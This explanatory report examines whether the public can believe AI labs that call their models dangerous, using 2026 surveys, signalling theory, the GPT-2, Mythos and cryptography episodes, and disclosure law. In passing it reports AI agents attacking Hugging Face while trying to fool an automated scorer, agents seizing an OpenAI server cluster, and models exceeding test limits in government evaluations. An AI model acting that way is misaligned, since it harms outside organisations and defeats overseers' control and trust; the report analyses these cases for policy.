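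### Surveys before and after July 2026

Most of the surveys took place before OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from its research with Bentley University, doesn't give interview dates or a sample size. But Semafor had reported the results by 29 July, so Gallup probably did most or all of the interviews before the admission.

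The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys, one from 17 February to 20 March and one from 16 June to 19 July. The second ended two days too early to capture a reaction. Only AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, clearly came afterwards.

| Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Adults | Answer | Earlier result | 2026 result |
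|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughlin | 6 May | 1,048 | Do not trust AI at all | 27% (August 2025) | 36% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% |
| Gallup | By 29 July | Not stated | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Gallup | By 29 July | Not stated | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% |
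| AP-NORC | 29 July–10 August | 1,036 | AI will do "more to hurt" society | 44% (2025) | 52% |

The 12.5-point gap between Annenberg's 39.5% and AP-NORC's 52% doesn't measure how many Americans the disclosures turned against AI, because the questions differed and Annenberg offered a middle answer, which 35% chose. Only AP-NORC asked the same question before and after July, and its earlier poll was in 2025. It found a rise of eight points. Gallup found a rise of the same size, probably before the admission, so much of AP-NORC's increase may have had nothing to do with the escapes.

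The two Annenberg surveys are more useful for studying the rumours of the spring. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between them, and the rumour that Mythos had hacked the National Security Agency was spreading when the second began. Pessimism about AI fell by 2.4 points between the surveys, a change small enough to be chance. They could detect a large shift, since opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. But they didn't ask whether people had heard either story or believed AI labs' warnings.

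Young adults became especially negative about AI. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. The share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%. Young adults also worried more about jobs, which could explain both changes without any rumours.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of rumours. Isolating it would require comparing people who had heard a particular rumour with similar people who hadn't, preferably by choosing at random who hears it.

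AP-NORC also asked what makes people likely to consider information factual. Sixty per cent said they were extremely or very likely to do so if it was based on data, and 49% if scientists had verified it. Only 13% said the same about verification by a business, which would include a lab's statement about its own model. The figure was 29% for a photograph or video, higher than the 19% for verification by federal agencies. That is worrying because anyone can generate a video of a robot fleeing the police. However, these answers show what people think should persuade them, and other things may persuade them in practice.

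### Does human-like language make people more afraid?

Critics of headlines about "rogue" models fear that describing AI in human terms misleads readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a milder form of this idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, 815 US residents answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles.

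Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like language. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles warning of catastrophe.

Human-like wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of their 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect predict the results.

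The catastrophe articles led readers to see AI's impact on society as less positive, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37, but this result is less secure because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The evidence on whether readers became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

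The experiment suggests that an article's claims matter more than whether it uses words like "think". It doesn't show that "rogue" is harmless in a headline. Hou and colleagues changed the wording but kept the facts the same, whereas "broke free from human control" can make readers believe something different happened. The researchers also measured opinions right after one reading, so years of such language could still have an effect.

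### Executives' warnings and a real case

The research company Engagious came closest to testing disbelief directly. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women listened to arguments for regulating AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part.

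The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the case, and many were horrified.

These results can't show what Americans in general think. Focus groups are small and not a random sample, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. It also doesn't say who paid for the research, although the aim was clearly to find messages that would build support for AI regulation. The August script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak argument about AI making people dumber, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason it worked. Engagious's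 summary of that story includes "deception", which could suggest that the models set out to fool people, although they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

Still, people who doubt warnings about AI may want it regulated. In July, the conservatives doubted the executives' warnings of a catastrophe, but participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they feared one. Many already had reasons to want rules for AI that didn't depend on believing anything an AI company said, such as concerns about jobs, privacy and harm to children.

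## Whether an AI lab can be believed when it calls its model dangerous

An AI lab that warns that its model is dangerous is also claiming to have built something powerful. A model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can probably do other difficult programming that customers would pay for. People therefore have a reason to doubt the warning even if they know nothing about the model.

### Warnings as advertising

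After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described a pattern in the company's communications in The Guardian. If OpenAI proclaims the danger loudly, he argued, "investors will hear how powerful it is". His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company five months later.

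OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, soon gave the critics more material by saying that the attack highlighted how good OpenAI's models were at cybersecurity, and that defenders should be able to use those abilities (Fortune, 2026). Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) quotes Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, who complained that the company's "warning" about its unreleased model "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Xinhua is China's state news agency and has its own reasons to criticise American companies, but Gkoutzis's point doesn't depend on them. The journalist Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, argues more broadly that talk of artificial general intelligence has helped AI companies attract investment and sell to businesses.

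None of this requires anyone to lie. Brockman's remark was promotional, but the attack had also shown it to be true.

On the other hand, calling a model dangerous invites investigations, restrictions and lawsuits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, commits the company to stop developing any model that reaches "critical" risk until it has specified suitable safeguards. Within days of the July admission, several AI safety experts told Nolan (2026), a Fortune reporter, that the models seemed to have reached that level. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether they had. Representative Ted Lieu, in a post quoted by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, justified the AI Kill Switch Act by citing the OpenAI incident and what he considered insufficient guardrails on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

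How much an admission hurts a lab depends on what it admits. Saying that its model could hack a bank may attract investors as well as a regulator, but saying that the model did hack one and the lab didn't notice also suggests to investors that the managers are careless. Platformer called the theory that such admissions are marketing "ridiculous" for a similar reason. But a lab can soften an admission through its wording. Hannes Cools told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that presenting the attack as an AI agent acting on its own takes some of the pressure off the company.

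### When talk is cheap

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a theory of what economists call cheap talk, in which someone with private information sends a message that takes no effort or expense to send and that the receiver can't check. The receiver can learn more from the message when the two sides' interests match more closely. If every lab gains by calling its model dangerous, even when it isn't, the public learns nothing from the claim.

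Crawford and Sobel's best-known example can be adapted to an AI lab. Suppose a model's danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the lab always wants the public's estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth. If the lab announced exact numbers, the public would subtract 0.1, so the lab would add more, and the numbers would soon become uninformative. At most two messages can stay believable, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The public would take these to mean about 0.15 and 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A lab whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other, and labs on either side of 0.3 do best by telling the truth.

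A lab that wants to exaggerate a little can therefore still give some information, but only vaguely, and it will use "dangerous" for most of the range. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, none of its announcements would be believable.

An action can convey more than a statement if a lab with nothing to report couldn't afford to copy it. In an example with invented numbers, a lab gains $500 million from seeming powerful and loses $200 million to added scrutiny. If people believe the lab when it calls its model dangerous, it gains $300 million overall whether or not the claim is true, so both kinds of lab will make the statement. An accompanying action separates them only if it costs more than this net gain for the lab with nothing to report, and less for the lab with a dangerous model.

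| Action alongside the statement | Cost to a lab with a dangerous model | Cost to a lab with nothing to report | Who would take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | Both |
| Two-week delay | $20 million | $50 million | Both |
| Six-month delay | $150 million | $400 million | Only the lab with a dangerous model |
| Cancelling the model | $800 million | $1.5 billion | Neither |

Delaying a release costs a lab less if its model is dangerous, because an early release would have led to lawsuits and emergency repairs. If the delay cost a lab with a safe model the same amount, no delay, however long, would show which lab had the dangerous model.

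If calling its model dangerous hurt a lab more than the publicity helped it, no lab would do so for the publicity. A lab that still gave the warning would be easier to believe, since it must have had another reason, such as a legal duty or the fear that someone else would reveal the problem. But punishing every admission heavily would also encourage labs to keep quiet.

The gain from exaggerating a model's abilities was probably unusually large in late 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in potentially record-breaking offerings. They wanted investors to see fast growth and governments to see acceptable risks. But a public offering also makes lying riskier, because American securities law lets investors sue over materially misleading statements. Executives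 who exaggerated to sell shares might have to defend their claims in court.

### When silence counts against a lab

The unravelling argument, that people treat a company's silence as bad news, comes from separate papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. It applies to information that a company can withhold but can't falsify. If it worked for AI labs, nobody would need to rely on the labs' honesty.

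The argument assumes that disclosure has few drawbacks, that buyers know the company has the information, and that they are suspicious enough when it says nothing. These conditions often don't hold for AI labs. Publishing the details of an attack may help criminals repeat it. A lab may also have nothing to disclose because it hasn't looked, as happened with Anthropic's April intrusion. In Jin, Luca and Martin's experimental game, many players weren't suspicious enough of silence.

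Another difficulty is that a lab's audiences disagree about what counts as bad news. If a lab won't discuss an unreleased model, an investor may assume the model is weak, while a regulator may assume it is dangerous. Reassuring one could alarm the other, so silence may suit the lab better than any answer.

### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, citing concerns about malicious uses such as producing misleading news articles, impersonating people and automating spam. It described the decision as an experiment. Headline writers called the model "too dangerous to release", a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. The company published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

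OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so the delay lost it hardly any sales, although some researchers resented being unable to study the full model. A lab with no real danger to report could easily have delayed a release too.

Outsiders could still check a good deal about GPT-2. Anyone could run the small version immediately, and in August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, released their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The announcement looks excessive for GPT-2 itself, but it was a reasonable warning about later language models, which did make spam and fake articles much cheaper to produce.

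Thickstun's argument is weaker on Microsoft's investment. The money came after the warning, but that doesn't show the warning attracted it. Microsoft also gained a large customer for its cloud computing service, and GPT-2's published results were impressive even without the warning.

OpenAI's later account of the episode caused another dispute. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage objected to an OpenAI post on safety because he thought it subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company could benefit from a warning that didn't come true, first from the attention and later by citing it as a lesson in excessive caution.

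### Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Xinhua. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling bomb shelters to chosen customers for $100 million.

Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so that criticism wasn't disinterested either. In September OpenAI rated its own Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity and planned to limit its strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers at first, Axios reported. Perhaps OpenAI had come to share Anthropic's concern, or perhaps it had noticed how well such warnings worked as marketing. The rating also shows the limits of a voluntary promise. Under the Preparedness Framework, a "critical" rating was supposed to seriously constrain OpenAI, but the company decides for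 itself when its safeguards are good enough to continue.

Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the selected group. This was a larger sacrifice than OpenAI's in 2019, because by 2026 a leading model could earn a lot of money. But Anthropic could still serve some of the world's richest companies, and exclusivity can increase demand. A lab short of computing power might have had to restrict access anyway. The restriction is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but a lab with a less dangerous model might also have been able to afford it.

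Results that outsiders could check are better evidence. Besides the vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox, the clearest example comes from Anthropic. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, and a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. HAWK was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

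*AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics. For the smallest test version, this cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process. They had no reason to flatter Anthropic, since confirming the weakness meant giving up their own candidate.

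Some claims of this kind are much easier to check than others. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result was a subtler saving in computation. A machine-checked proof can help with such a result, but experts still have to check that the theorem describes the right problem.

The HAWK result, which came more than three months after Anthropic's warning, supports the claim that Mythos was unusually capable. It can't show how much harm an unrestricted release would have done. Neither attack affected any system in use, and the damage would have depended on who used the model and how quickly defenders reacted.

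### The cryptography statement

In late November 2026, rumours circulated that AI labs had found ways to break widely used encryption. In one version, somebody had discovered a fast method of factoring large numbers, which could expose messages protected by RSA, a common encryption system. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found no public evidence of a practical break, and Anthropic did not reply to Otto's questions.

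Part of the rumour proved true within days. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected systems in use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) confirmed, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the current American post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not confirm the version of the rumour about factoring.

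The companies promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Every large company will have to make the move eventually, so the only added burden is having to hurry. The labs also withheld their methods, and so gave up, at least for now, the credit for what may be important mathematics.

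Telling the government may have hurt the labs more. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already made the labs shut down their AI cryptography research and had proposed rules for future work. If the report is right, the labs faced a kind of restriction that the advertising argument leaves out. But this is good evidence of their sincerity only if they expected the restriction when they came forward.

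Outsiders could check very little, because the companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. Anyone who connects to the labs' websites can see whether they offer post-quantum encryption, but outsiders will not be able to see whether the labs' internal systems have made the promised move.

Other people vouched for the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). But Whitehouse's agency had heard about the discovery from its American partner, and Prince from a briefing,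 so their statements aren't independent evidence. The NSA's confirmation is the most valuable because the agency employs many people who can judge the mathematics and would gain little by helping to promote two AI companies.

The lack of detail also led to new guesses, several of which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's wording that some common elliptic-curve systems were probably broken or much weaker than thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Prince advised people to assume that both elliptic-curve systems and RSA were at risk. Within hours of the government's warning, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for almost 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins to newer addresses. Fear may have prompted their owners to do this, but outsiders can't tell.

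A lab can sometimes prove an ability without revealing its method. If it could factor very large numbers, it could publish the factors of an unsolved number from the public puzzles that the company RSA set in 1991, and anyone could check the answer by multiplying. But attackers would also learn which system was weak. This kind of proof also wouldn't work for a discovery that reduces the computation an attack needs but leaves the attack impractical.

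### Who could check a lab's warning

A lab can back up its warning in several ways, which differ in who checks the claim, how long the checking takes, and how much disclosing more detail would help an attacker.

| Remedy | Who can check? | What can they check? | How soon? | Security cost of telling more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing admissions | Victims and suppliers | Whether their own records match | Days, once they know where to look | May expose flaws that nobody has fixed |
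| Outside assessors | A few experts | The models, logs or proofs they receive | Usually weeks | More people hold sensitive material |
| Incident reports required by law | A government office | Whatever the report contains | 1–15 days after discovery | Low while the report is confidential |
| Protected whistleblowers | Regulators, courts and sometimes journalists | Whether internal documents match public statements | Unpredictable | A disclosure may include attack methods |
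| Fixed disclosure formats | Anyone | What the lab left out or later changed | The same day | Low if the lab can mark details as withheld |

OpenAI admitted that its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Embarrassing admissions like this are believable because a lab that wanted only to look powerful would leave them out. But the lab still chooses what to admit, and a small embarrassment can distract people from a larger one. Philip Torr told Scientific American (2026) that some companies might have been less forthcoming than OpenAI and Hugging Face, and that independent safety research was increasingly crucial.

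Outside assessors don't have to rely on the lab's summary, but they may still need the lab to give them access. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* reports that agents, including Astra, later took over a whole cluster of OpenAI's research servers, and that the company did not let the investigators look into it. If so, readers could mistake a careful report on one incident for reassurance about the others.

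A government institute can choose its own tests and publish a comparison of competing labs' models that people wouldn't believe if it came from one of those labs. According to Xinhua, the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly exceeded the limits of its tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The testers had given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the numbers don't predict how the public products behave.

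Assessors should look for exaggeration as well as concealment. On 16 November Anthropic sent several cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. These results were separate from the secret discoveries. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the new attack needed a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best known attacks. The group called the attack's scale "galactic" and advised people to continue moving to the new standards. Readers who had seen only the claim that an AI had found a faster kind of attack could easily have concluded that they should stop.

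The group is reasonably independent, though only informally. Otto reports that an Anthropic employee announced it while stressing that it wasn't an Anthropic group. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity, and it doesn't explain on its website how it chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority. Anthropic also put the lattice results online, so other cryptographers could check the group's judgement. They can't do this for the weaknesses the labs are keeping secret. Soghoian argues that the government should brief cryptographers on these weaknesses and allow them to talk.

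### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

As enacted, the law defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but not one that only harms another company's computers. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, so the law may well not have required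 a report. The Act also doesn't cover models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, even if they are dangerous.

The Act also requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries or the incident reports through California's public-records law, so while they may help the state respond to an incident, they won't help a reader decide whether to believe a press release.

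The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could cover exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which wouldn't deter the hypothetical lab with $300 million to gain.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that gives them two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act's reporting duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

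The Act is least clear about internal testing, where the escapes of 2026 began, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption may cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, less well. It also excludes tests in real-world conditions, but that wording seems to refer to planned trials, not a test that reaches a real company by accident.

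### Whistleblowers and a standard form

Hardly anyone except a lab's employees can compare its public warnings with its internal documents. California protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of its frontier AI law. Since that law bans misleading statements, the protection could in principle extend to someone who reports that a warning was exaggerated. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A marketing manager who was asked to make a model sound frightening would probably have to rely on other laws. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

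An employee's warning can also be more credible when the employee gives up money to be free to make it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the threat. He would have been unlikely to do this if he privately thought the danger was invented, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. He could still be wrong about the risk.

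Legal protection means that people who report danger have less to lose, so their reports are weaker evidence of sincerity. That drawback is worth accepting if the reports go to people who can check documents. A confidential channel to a regulator also makes it less likely that someone will publish an attack method to prove their claim.

A fixed disclosure format would help readers who have no access to documents. For every incident, a lab could state which model was involved, what its instructions were, which safeguards were off, and whether it had reached the internet, entered another organisation's systems or copied itself. The lab would also give the dates when the incident began and when staff noticed and stopped it, and name anyone outside the lab who had confirmed the account. It could mark a detail as unknown or withheld, but couldn't leave it out. An empty "confirmed by" box would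 make the lab's silence easier to notice, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on readers noticing it.

The lab would have to fill in the form for every incident above a fixed threshold, including dull ones. Otherwise, it would do so only when the answers made it look powerful or responsible. The lab could still give false answers, so the form would work best alongside outside checks.

A lab that needs to keep a finding secret can immediately publish a hash of the document describing it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the document, and it changes if anyone alters the text. If the lab first adds some random text to the document to prevent guessing, the hash reveals nothing useful about the contents. When the lab eventually publishes the document, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text is the same. Anthropic and OpenAI could have done this in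 December without naming any algorithm. People could then verify later what the labs had written down by that date, though not whether it was correct.
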